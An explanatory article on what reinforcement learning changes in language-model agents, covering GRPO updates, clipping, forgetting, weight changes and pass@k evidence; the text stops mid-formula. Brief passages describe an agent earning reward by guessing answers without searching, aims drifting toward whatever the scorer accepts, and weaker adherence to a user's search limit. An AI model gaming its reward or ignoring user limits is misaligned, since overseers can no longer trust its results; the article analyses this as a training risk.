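# What reinforcement learning changes in a language-model agent that prompting and supervised fine-tuning do not

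## How prompting, supervised training and reinforcement learning each shape an agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. An agent built on such a model can also search the web, run commands or edit files, and use the results to choose its next action. Developers have three main ways to produce this behaviour. They can write instructions (prompting), train the model to reproduce examples of the task done well (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), or let it attempt the task many times and strengthen whatever led to success (reinforcement learning, or RL). Recent agents usually combine all three, with most of the effort going into RL. Researchers disagree about what RL contributes that prompting and SFT do not.

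### The agent loop

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about the nationality of a film's director to show why certain tasks need more than one step. An agent whose only tool is a search engine has to find out who directed the film before it can look up that person's nationality. The second query contains a name that only the first search supplies, and repeating the first search doesn't help. *Self-Critique Guided Iterative Reasoning for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2025) gives a real example in which the film is *Cuidado con las imitaciones*, the director is José María Forqué, and the answer is "Spanish".

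*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and a search agent works the same way. A program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's question. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model answers. For the film question, the model writes a query for the film, receives a paragraph naming Forqué, writes a query for Forqué, receives a second paragraph, and answers.

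Engineers call the surrounding program the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task. SFT and RL change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, while prompting and harness design leave them unchanged.

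### What each method does to the film agent

Prompting changes the agent's input. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained search agents, used a template of a few sentences with instructions to reason whenever new information arrived, put any search query between two markers, search any number of times, and put the answer between two other markers. A developer could also add a strategy, such as "find the director first, then search for the director's nationality". None of this requires training data, but the model's skill at writing a good query, or at noticing that a paragraph describes the wrong film, still depends on its earlier training.

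SFT needs demonstrations, which are complete records of a search done properly, including the reasoning, the queries and the answer. Zhai and colleagues built 200 of them from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset whose annotations mark the facts that support each answer. Half of the 200 questions had the two-step structure of the film question. Training raises the probability of each token in a demonstration, given the tokens before it, but skips the retrieved paragraphs because the agent has no reason to learn to write the search engine's results. After enough examples, a model that has just read a paragraph about a film becomes more likely to write a query with the director's name in it. It learns this from searches that someone else composed, and it practises recovering from a bad query only if the demonstrations include bad queries. Good demonstrations are also hard to collect at scale,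 which Jin and colleagues give as a reason for turning to RL.

For RL, a developer needs questions with known answers, a working search engine, and a program that scores the result, but no demonstrations of how to search. Zhai and colleagues had the model attempt each of the same 200 questions in groups of eight, scoring an attempt 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, GRPO, makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Although the score depends only on the final answer, the update applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt, including its search queries. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, which also rewarded only the final answer, the model learned to call the search engine more often during training.

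Zhai and colleagues' scoring rule ignored capital letters, articles and trailing punctuation, but such a rule still gives no credit for "Spain" when the expected answer is "Spanish". An agent that guesses "Spanish" from the film's Spanish title, without searching, earns full marks. RL reinforces that guess just as it would reinforce an answer found by searching.

RL also has trouble when the model never succeeds at a task. If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same score, and comparing them within the group gives the algorithm no signal to learn from. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques*, a vendor's guide for developers, accordingly recommends RL for models that succeed inconsistently, and SFT first for models that rarely get even the format right. This is sensible engineering, but it means developers tend to apply RL to tasks the model can already sometimes do, where a gain in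 reliability is easy to mistake for a new skill.

### Human feedback, checkable answers and long tasks

Reinforcement learning (RL) covers several practices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. This suits qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or tone. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the preference model with a function that checks the response, for example by testing whether a number is correct or a stated constraint is met. Most experiments on what RL changes use RLVR because checkable answers make success easy to count.

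Agentic RL differs in the length of the task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe preference-based training as a decision problem with a single step: one prompt, one response, end. Training maximizes the expected reward of that response,

J = E[ r(a) ],

where a is the response and r its reward. An agent instead passes through a series of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, takes an action aₜ in each, and sees only part of the world at any moment (here, whatever its searches have returned). Training maximizes the expected total,

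J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where γ is a discount that gives later rewards slightly less weight. With a reward for the final answer only, every term is zero except the last, and the training has to work out from one number at the end whether the earlier queries were any good. The source of the reward and the length of the task are independent choices. The film agent has both a checkable answer and several steps, so it counts as RLVR and as agentic RL.

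### From instruction tuning to trained agents

Developers first made language models into usable assistants by instruction tuning, which is SFT on examples of instructions and good responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) added human feedback, and its pipeline became the template for others, according to the survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026). RL became central with OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Tulu 3 came between the two, and its verifiable-reward stage used only about 10,000 prompts; the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as a precursor of DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o3 then combined such reasoning with tools, and Zhang and colleagues describe researchers turning from fixed sets of preferences to training in live environments. By 2026 this was ordinary practice.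 *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a model for scientific work whose developers ran SFT first, then RL on many kinds of task in parallel with separate RL in interactive environments, and finally combined the results in one model.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger pipeline. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. After general training on text and code, the company trained two specialist versions, one for agentic work and one for alignment, and merged them by having a single model learn from both. Each specialist went through a short SFT phase and then RL. For the agentic specialist, SFT covered the chat format, the syntax of tool calls and some reasoning behaviour. Its training data came from attempts by an earlier version of the model, which the developers filtered for correctness. The RL phase used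 nearly a million tasks, filtered down from several million, and produced over 100 million rollouts (complete attempts) in four weeks. Half of the rollouts took more than about 12 minutes.

In that run, the agentic specialist did not train on search or browsing tasks until 83% of the way through. Its score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, still rose from 50.1 at the 27% mark to 57.9 at the 83% mark. Something it learned on mathematics, science and programming carried over to search, but we can't identify it from these scores, which are success rates on single attempts.

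### Why a higher score is ambiguous

Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt, or ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If the film agent answers a certain question correctly 2% of the time, its pass@1 on that question is 2%. In 64 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so pass@64 is about 73%.

In practice nobody knows the 2% in advance. Researchers run n attempts, count the c successes, and compute

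pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of picks that contain no success. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, pass@8 comes to about 24%.

Zhai and colleagues give the example of RL raising pass@1 from 30% to 60%. On a test of 100 questions, two different changes could produce this gain. In the first, the untrained agent always answers 30 questions correctly and never the other 70, and training adds 30 that it could never answer before. In the second, the untrained agent answers 60 questions correctly half the time, and training makes it answer those same 60 every time. Pass@64 distinguishes the two cases because, before training, it is 30% in the first and practically 60% in the second. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to reasoning models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize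 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, starting a dispute about how to interpret the results.

Zero successes in 64 attempts doesn't prove that an agent can't answer a question, because an agent with a 2% success rate will fail all 64 about a quarter of the time. The measure also counts lucky guesses. If the answer is "Spanish", an agent that names nationalities at random will eventually get it right. Yue and colleagues had the same concern about mathematics, so they read samples of the models' reasoning to check that correct answers came from correct steps.

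### What might have changed

Reinforcement learning can do more than add abilities and improve reliability. The film agent may have changed its strategy, for instance by searching where it used to answer from memory, or by checking that two directors don't share a name. What it learned may generalize to a question about a novelist's birthplace, or apply only to films. Its instruction following may have improved or worsened. For example, it may be less likely to obey a user's limit of two searches, since the reward never counted searches. Its robustness, meaning how well its score holds up when someone rewords the prompt or swaps the harness, may have risen or fallen. Its aims may also have shifted from finding the answer towards producing whatever string the scoring program accepts. These changes can occur in any combination, so each needs to be measured separately.

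Developers' descriptions don't settle what each training method contributes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, describes the training after mid-training as "eliciting, refining and adding model capabilities", a phrase that doesn't separate the three effects. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and search, says that SFT establishes "response modes" and RL "yields capability gains". This describes each stage's role in the pipeline but leaves open whether SFT on the same tasks would have produced the same gains.

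Comparing finished products doesn't isolate the effect of the training method either. Products also differ in their data, computing budgets and prompts, and the companies behind the leading models haven't published the full details. The harness and tools alone can account for a large difference. Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model by RL on the same questions with and without a search engine. Averaged over seven datasets, the version with search answered 43% of questions correctly, compared with 28% for the version without it. Someone who didn't know how the two agents were built might attribute that gap to the training method. Even Beam's before-and-after comparisons compare a short SFT phase with a vast RL phase on far more tasks.

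A fair comparison of prompting, SFT and RL keeps everything else the same. Zhai and colleagues came close. They compared three versions of an agent, one given only instructions, one trained with SFT and one trained with RL, using the same 7-billion-parameter model, search tool and 200 training questions. But the SFT version learned from 200 demonstrations built with knowledge of where the answers were, while the RL version learned from about 16,000 of its own attempts, made by going through the questions ten times with eight attempts at each. Most experiments this well controlled use models of roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than Beam.

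## What a reinforcement learning update does to the model

SFT and RL change a model's weights by the same basic operation. Both compute how changing each weight would affect the model's probability of writing a piece of text, then adjust the weights slightly. SFT makes every demonstration more likely and counts them all equally, while in RL an attempt's score determines whether the update makes that attempt more or less likely, and how strongly.

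### The two objectives

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write both objectives as losses, quantities that training makes as small as possible:

L_SFT = −E[ log π(y|x) ], where y comes from a fixed set of demonstrations,

L_RL = −E[ A(x, y) · log π(y|x) ], where y comes from the model itself.

A(x, y) is the advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than the model's other responses to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. Setting A to 1 and taking y from the demonstrations turns the second formula into the first.

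For an agent, y is a whole attempt, including paragraphs that came from the search engine. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows why training doesn't require knowing how the search engine works. The probability of an attempt is a product of the probabilities of the model's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient (the direction of the nudge). This leaves a sum with one term for each token the model wrote, each multiplied by the advantage.

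### One update, with numbers

Take the film question again, and suppose that two of the agent's eight attempts end in the right answer. GRPO computes each attempt's advantage from its reward r and the rewards of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two upward pushes add up to 3.46, and so do the six downward ones.

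Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If all eight attempts open with the same query for the film, two of them raise that query's probability and six lower it by the same total. The query's probability therefore hardly changes, so the update takes effect where the attempts differ. The cancellation is exact only for attempts of equal length, because standard GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens.

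Suppose the eight attempts differ right after the first search. The agent has a 25% chance of searching for the director, which it did in both successful attempts, and otherwise answers from memory, which it did in all six failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat this as a choice between two tokens. The model holds a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Averaged over the eight attempts, the push on each score is about 0.43, upward for searching and downward for answering. If training moves each score by a tenth of that, the probability of searching rises from 25% to about 26.7%. Each step has a small effect, but a training run makes hundreds or thousands of them.

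The pushes depend on how hard the question is for the model:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The largest pushes go to rare outcomes, which are successes on hard questions and failures on easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates these pushes, because the standard deviation is small when nearly all the attempts have the same result. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so our two successes would get +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each. A drawback, according to the textbook, is that this variant gives less weight to questions with a single success in the group, which may be exactly the ones worth learning from.

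### Clipping and the KL penalty

Developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on the same batch of attempts. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. GRPO therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio ρ between its probability now and its probability when the model wrote it, and maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip holds the ratio within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a common value, the push on the search token stops once its probability has gone from 25% to 30%. The push against answering from memory stops when that option has fallen from 75% to 60%. Clipping only cancels a push that has already moved a token far enough in the intended direction. If a token has drifted the wrong way, the full push still applies.

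The next batch comes from the updated model, and clipping then measures change from that model. Clipping therefore limits how far the model moves on each batch, but not how far it moves over the whole of training. With only one gradient step per batch, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping does nothing. Clipping also restricts rare tokens, because a token that starts at a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. The textbook says this can cause training to miss important but unlikely reasoning steps. Some newer algorithms limit the size of a token's contribution to the update without removing it.

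The KL penalty does limit total distance. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before RL, π_ref, and subtract from the objective a multiple of

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

averaged over responses from the current model. The penalty grows as the model comes to write things that the frozen copy would have found unlikely. It was standard in RLHF, where it guards against the model drifting into odd text that the preference model happens to like. Many developers of reasoning models now switch it off, according to the textbook.

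### Training on the model's own successes

A cruder form of RL sets A to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The loss then becomes −E[ log π(y|x) ] over the model's own correct responses. This is the SFT loss, with demonstrations that the model wrote and a program filtered. Shenfeld and colleagues call this 1–0 Reinforce. When developers collect the correct responses once and train on that fixed set, the method is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

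Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that always give a correct answer, the one produced by this filtering is closest to the original in KL divergence. Suppose the film agent is right 25% of the time, with 20 points coming from searching twice and nearly all of the other 5 from lucky guesses. Discarding the failures leaves an agent that searches twice about 80% of the time and guesses about 20% of the time, the same four-to-one ratio as before. Its divergence from the original is ln 4, or 1.39. Now suppose someone writes demonstrations that always use another correct route, one the model would take once in a thousand attempts. An agent that copies them perfectly is also always right, but its divergence from the original is ln 1000, or 6.9.

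Full RL adds three things to one round of filtered SFT: fresh attempts from the current model, a penalty on failures, and repetition. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of the first two by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on chemistry questions with four different objectives. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce use fresh attempts, while SFT and SimPO use fixed data from outside the model. Only GRPO and SimPO penalize failures. They compared how much each method forgot for a given gain in chemistry, and found that 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like SFT. This contradicts a paper from the same year in which Lai and colleagues attributed RL's resistance to forgetting to its negative examples.

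The penalty seems to matter more for accuracy. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with ordinary GRPO and with a version that set all negative advantages to zero. Averaged over maths, programming and instruction following, ordinary GRPO scored 73.4, the version without penalties 68.8, and SFT 62.1. In maths alone, the version without penalties did worse than SFT (58.5 against 61.9), so training a model only on its own successes does not always beat training it on good demonstrations.

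It is a little surprising that the penalty helps, because subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change the expected direction of the update for a given question, as the textbook shows. The subtraction only makes individual updates less noisy. The gap that Ren and colleagues measured probably comes partly from that noise, which is considerable with a handful of attempts per question, and partly from a change in weighting, because questions the model nearly always gets right contribute very little without penalties.

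Repeated sampling and updating changes the data the model learns from. A fixed set of filtered successes contains only what the starting model could do. Once an update has raised a behaviour from 1% to 5% of attempts, the next batch contains five times as many examples of it, along with anything new the updated model tries. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) reports one sign of the difference. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning left 91% of the weights unchanged, while an iterated version left 69% unchanged, close to the figure for GRPO.

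### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, and how often that happens depends steeply on the success rate. A group of eight has a 90% chance of containing a success when the success rate is 25%, a 15% chance when it is 2%, and only a 0.8% chance when it is 0.1%. Zhai and colleagues trained their search agent for ten passes, with eight attempts per question in each pass. If the success rate on a question stayed at 0.1%, that run would have about a 7.7% chance of ever producing a success on it. Groups of 64 would raise the chance per pass to about 6%, but would require eight times as many attempts. Progress on easier questions may also raise the success rate, and a lone success gets the largest push in the table above.

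Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this dependence by changing how likely a behaviour was before RL began. They chose a trivial behaviour, producing the movie quote "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". They used three versions of each of four small Qwen models: the unmodified model, SFT+, in which they used SFT to make the quote more common, and SFT−, which they trained against the quote until it almost never appeared. Then they ran RL with a reward for producing the exact quote and counted how often it appeared in 10,000 samples.

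| Model | Unmodified, before and after RL | SFT+, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

Every SFT− version stayed at zero. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then converged quickly, as one would expect if early successes are rare and each one makes the next more likely. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10.0%, a twentyfold increase, and more training might have raised it further, although Clay and colleagues write that it "failed entirely".

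They repeated the experiment with one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task is to find how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts. RL that rewarded only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while the SFT+ version went from 26.6% to 85.9%. In the movie-quote experiment, by contrast, a model starting at 3.5% reached 99.9%. The starting probability matters a great deal, but there is no single threshold above which RL works.

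Partial credit avoids this problem because it can give failed attempts different scores. For the AIME problem, Clay and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model check each attempt for five milestones, such as finding the relation between x and y or counting (0, 0) only once, with later milestones earning more credit. With this reward, the unmodified model reached 92.2%, slightly better than the SFT+ version. For the movie quote, they scored attempts by edit distance from the target, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B then reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%.

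Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with almost no presence in the original model. Their results support a narrower claim. Qwen3-8B started at 0.00% and stayed there even with the edit-distance reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0%. On the AIME problem, the SFT− version's average reward climbed to about 0.6 without a single right answer. Both the near miss 118 and completing all five milestones earn that score, so the model may have relearned the method while still avoiding the number it had learned not to write. The milestones also required someone to know the solution to this problem in advance, and nobody has such a reward for most agent tasks.

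They also tried uninformative rewards, drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each response. With 10,000 varied prompts, an instruction-tuned version of the open model OLMo 3 collapsed on every benchmark after about 400 steps. With 100 maths prompts, the damage was mostly limited to maths. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while scores for general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only two or three points. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at maths under similar treatment. Clay and colleagues suggest that likely responses come up most often and so collect most of the chance rewards, which helps a model whose likely responses are already good. This explanation is incomplete, because a random score also falls below the group's average about half the time, and the updates cancel on average. Any net effect would have to come from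 noise that accumulates over many steps, or from clipping. Whatever the cause, a better score after RL doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A model that learns a new task may get worse at others. To compare this effect in SFT and RL, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, then tested the resulting models on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. At equal performance on the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all of their old abilities and the SFT models had lost a good deal. The SFT losses were worst when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with sharp drops in other abilities. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that learned to pick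 up a can showed the same pattern when the researchers tested it on opening and closing drawers.

None of these RL runs used a KL penalty, so something else kept the models close to where they started. The researchers attribute this to the effect described in the film example. RL reweights responses the model already gives, so it tends towards the nearest correct solution, while SFT moves the model towards whatever solution the demonstrations contain. They prove that policy-gradient training ends at the correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, but the proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, and a large neural network's policies may not belong to that family.

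To test whether KL divergence on the new task governs forgetting, the researchers built a model small enough to train to completion many times. This network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained on a new task, which was to label each even number with any even digit and each odd number with any odd digit. Many different labellings are fully correct, just as the film agent could reach "Spanish" by different routes. When forgetting on the clothing pictures was plotted against KL divergence on the new task, the results followed a single curve regardless of training method. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, the fit was weaker but still substantial (R² = 0.71).

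Shenfeld and colleagues' most telling experiment used SFT. In the miniature task, they could calculate which fully correct labelling was closest to the original network. A network trained on that labelling with SFT forgot less than the RL version did. SFT on outputs from an RL-trained network also matched RL's results. RL's advantage here therefore lies in the data it generates, and a developer who could obtain equally close data some other way could get the same protection from SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't yet know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

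### How many weights change

Comparing the weights before and after training measures more literally how far the model moved. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for publicly released models and found that RL had left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. Several of the models at the high end were trained with DPO or similar methods, which learn from fixed pairs of better and worse responses and which the textbook doesn't count as RL. The finding holds without them, since 68.5% of the weights were unchanged in a DeepSeek maths model trained with GRPO and 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of RL with no SFT beforehand.

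The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the network. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two runs, training only those weights and freezing the rest, they got almost the same models, with slightly better test scores. They also looked at why so many weights stayed the same, and found that a KL penalty made almost no difference (69.8% were unchanged with it and 68.8% without it) but the source of the training text mattered. SFT on the model's own filtered answers left most weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text changed more than 90% of them.

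Shenfeld and colleagues argued that much of this apparent lack of change came from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. When they ran the same training in 32-bit precision, performance was identical, but practically all the weights changed slightly.

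Later work has refined the objection. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that most developers keep a 32-bit master copy, in which small updates add up, and use bfloat16 only for running the model. A typical weight must then move in a consistent direction for about 13 steps before its bfloat16 version changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that RL does tend to change certain weights, and that rounding amplifies this tendency but doesn't create it. It reports that the weights RL visibly changes overlap less than expected by chance with the "principal" weights, which contribute most to a layer's dominant directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds the same contrast between RL and SFT in bfloat16, but also that the share of unchanged weights falls as RL continues.

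The safest reading is that RL makes small updates, and that a large share of the weights stay unchanged mostly because rounding erases those updates. SFT models use the same number format, but their changes are large enough to survive rounding.

Ren and colleagues measured the overall length of the change to the weights. In maths, it was 6.50 for SFT, 2.36 for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 0.78 for RL, with similar ratios in programming and instruction following. Most of the drop comes with the switch to text that the model wrote itself. They attribute part of the rest to the advantages, which shrink as the model improves. If the model solves a question with probability p, the average size of a GRPO advantage is about 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.87 at a success rate of 25%, 0.44 at 95% and zero at 100%. RL therefore stops learning from questions that the model has mastered, while SFT keeps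 giving each demonstration full weight. Questions that the model continues to solve half the time keep producing the largest advantages, so the updates die away only if the model masters its training questions or fails them completely.

That study tested model merging, in which developers add together the weight changes from separate training runs to get one model with both skills. With a merging method that discards minor changes and resolves conflicts of sign, pairs of SFT models lost 19% of their performance on average and pairs of RL models lost 7%. With plain averaging, SFT pairs lost 22% and RL pairs lost 17%, and on logic puzzles even the RL models lost more than half their score. *Sparsity Curse* gives another reason for caution, finding that the changes in several RL models point in unrelated directions, while those in SFT models share common directions. Mukherjee and colleagues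 had found that two RL runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights (60% overlap, where chance would give 37%). Both findings can be true because two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions.

### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

RL can improve a model's performance substantially by adjusting very few parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used RL to adjust only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%. SFT reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

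Their method replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ( v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions already present in W, the P matrices are random and fixed, and the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on are all that training may adjust. The same few numbers apply throughout the network. They work like 13 dials that each turn billions of weights slightly and in concert. This is almost the opposite of the pattern that Mukherjee and colleagues described, in which a minority of weights changed with almost no restriction on direction. As both are enough for large gains, neither is likely to be the essential form of what RL does.

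Morris and colleagues explain the gap between RL and SFT by the amount and kind of information each method trains on. In their GSM8K runs, the model made four attempts at each problem, so the rewards carried at most four bits per problem, all about whether the attempts succeeded. A written solution contains far more information, most of it about phrasing and layout. SFT doesn't separate the parts that matter from the rest, so the model's few trainable parameters have to fit all of it. This explanation is still a hypothesis, though it fits the results.

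Another table in the same paper, with a baseline from earlier work, puts the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version at 91.8%. The 12-point difference between the two baselines suggests that part of the headline jump from 76% reflects the prompt or answer format, which a few parameters could plausibly fix. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the model went from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full training. Qwen models also responded better than Llama models to such small updates, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.

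Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, extended the result to ten models from four families and dropped the policy gradient. With one to four dials, they could try a setting, count how many problems the model solved, and use a statistical search method to choose the next setting. This matched or beat GRPO's gains on the training tasks with about 30% of the computation. At this scale, then, the gain requires only a score for the model's own attempts and some way of searching, not anything specific to GRPO's update.

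Changes inside the network can also be confined to a few components and still matter. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) traced which attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, were active when small models solved maths problems. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, SFT activated many new heads, most of which stayed active to the end of training. GRPO switched a smaller number on and off as the reward rose and fell, and ended with only a few. Park, Jeong and Kang then took the heads that GRPO on GSM8K had activated after 100 steps and halved their output in the untrained model. Accuracy on a general maths benchmark rose from 56% to 63%, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, a difference of three answers on a 30-problem test. In a related 1.5-billion-parameter model, disabling heads associated with trivia questions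 reduced several maths and science scores to zero. Small models are evidently fragile when their heads are altered, which makes it hard to say what any one head does.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found only a loose relationship between weight changes and behaviour when they looked for predictors of forgetting. In their miniature task, three measures of weight change predicted forgetting with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, compared with 0.96 for KL divergence. Some networks forgot little despite large weight changes, while others forgot a lot after small ones.

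## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

RL usually changes a model only slightly, and GRPO gets no training signal from a question on which every attempt fails. This suggests that RL mostly makes a model do more often what it could already do sometimes. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models before and after RL, with k as high as about a thousand. The RL-trained models usually solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models caught up or overtook them when given many.

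### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues took most of their RL-trained models from other groups' public releases and compared each with the model it started from. For maths, the starting models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained the RL versions with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. On six maths benchmarks, the base and RL-trained models generally made 128 attempts per problem on the larger sets and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of American competition problems. Yue and colleagues also tested programming, with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and maths problems with pictures. They left worked examples out of the prompts because these might have given the base models extra help.

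The RL versions scored higher than the base models on a single attempt. As the number of attempts k grew, the base models' scores rose faster and overtook those of the RL versions somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other RL models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, lost an initial lead of nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. Results in programming and visual maths followed the same pattern.

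The researchers also ran their own training, which let them watch the change develop. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and held back 821 similar ones for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
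| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled on the test problems, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about 5 points, or 43 problems. At training step 150, the drop was only about 7 problems. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results, and three of them finished slightly above the base model on these test problems. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, all six algorithms finished above the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). So the evidence that RL failed to widen the set of solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that RL shrank it.

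The pattern is similar for individual problems. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, the number solved fell from 23 to 20 after RL, but the 20 included one that the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Their most direct evidence was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

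perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

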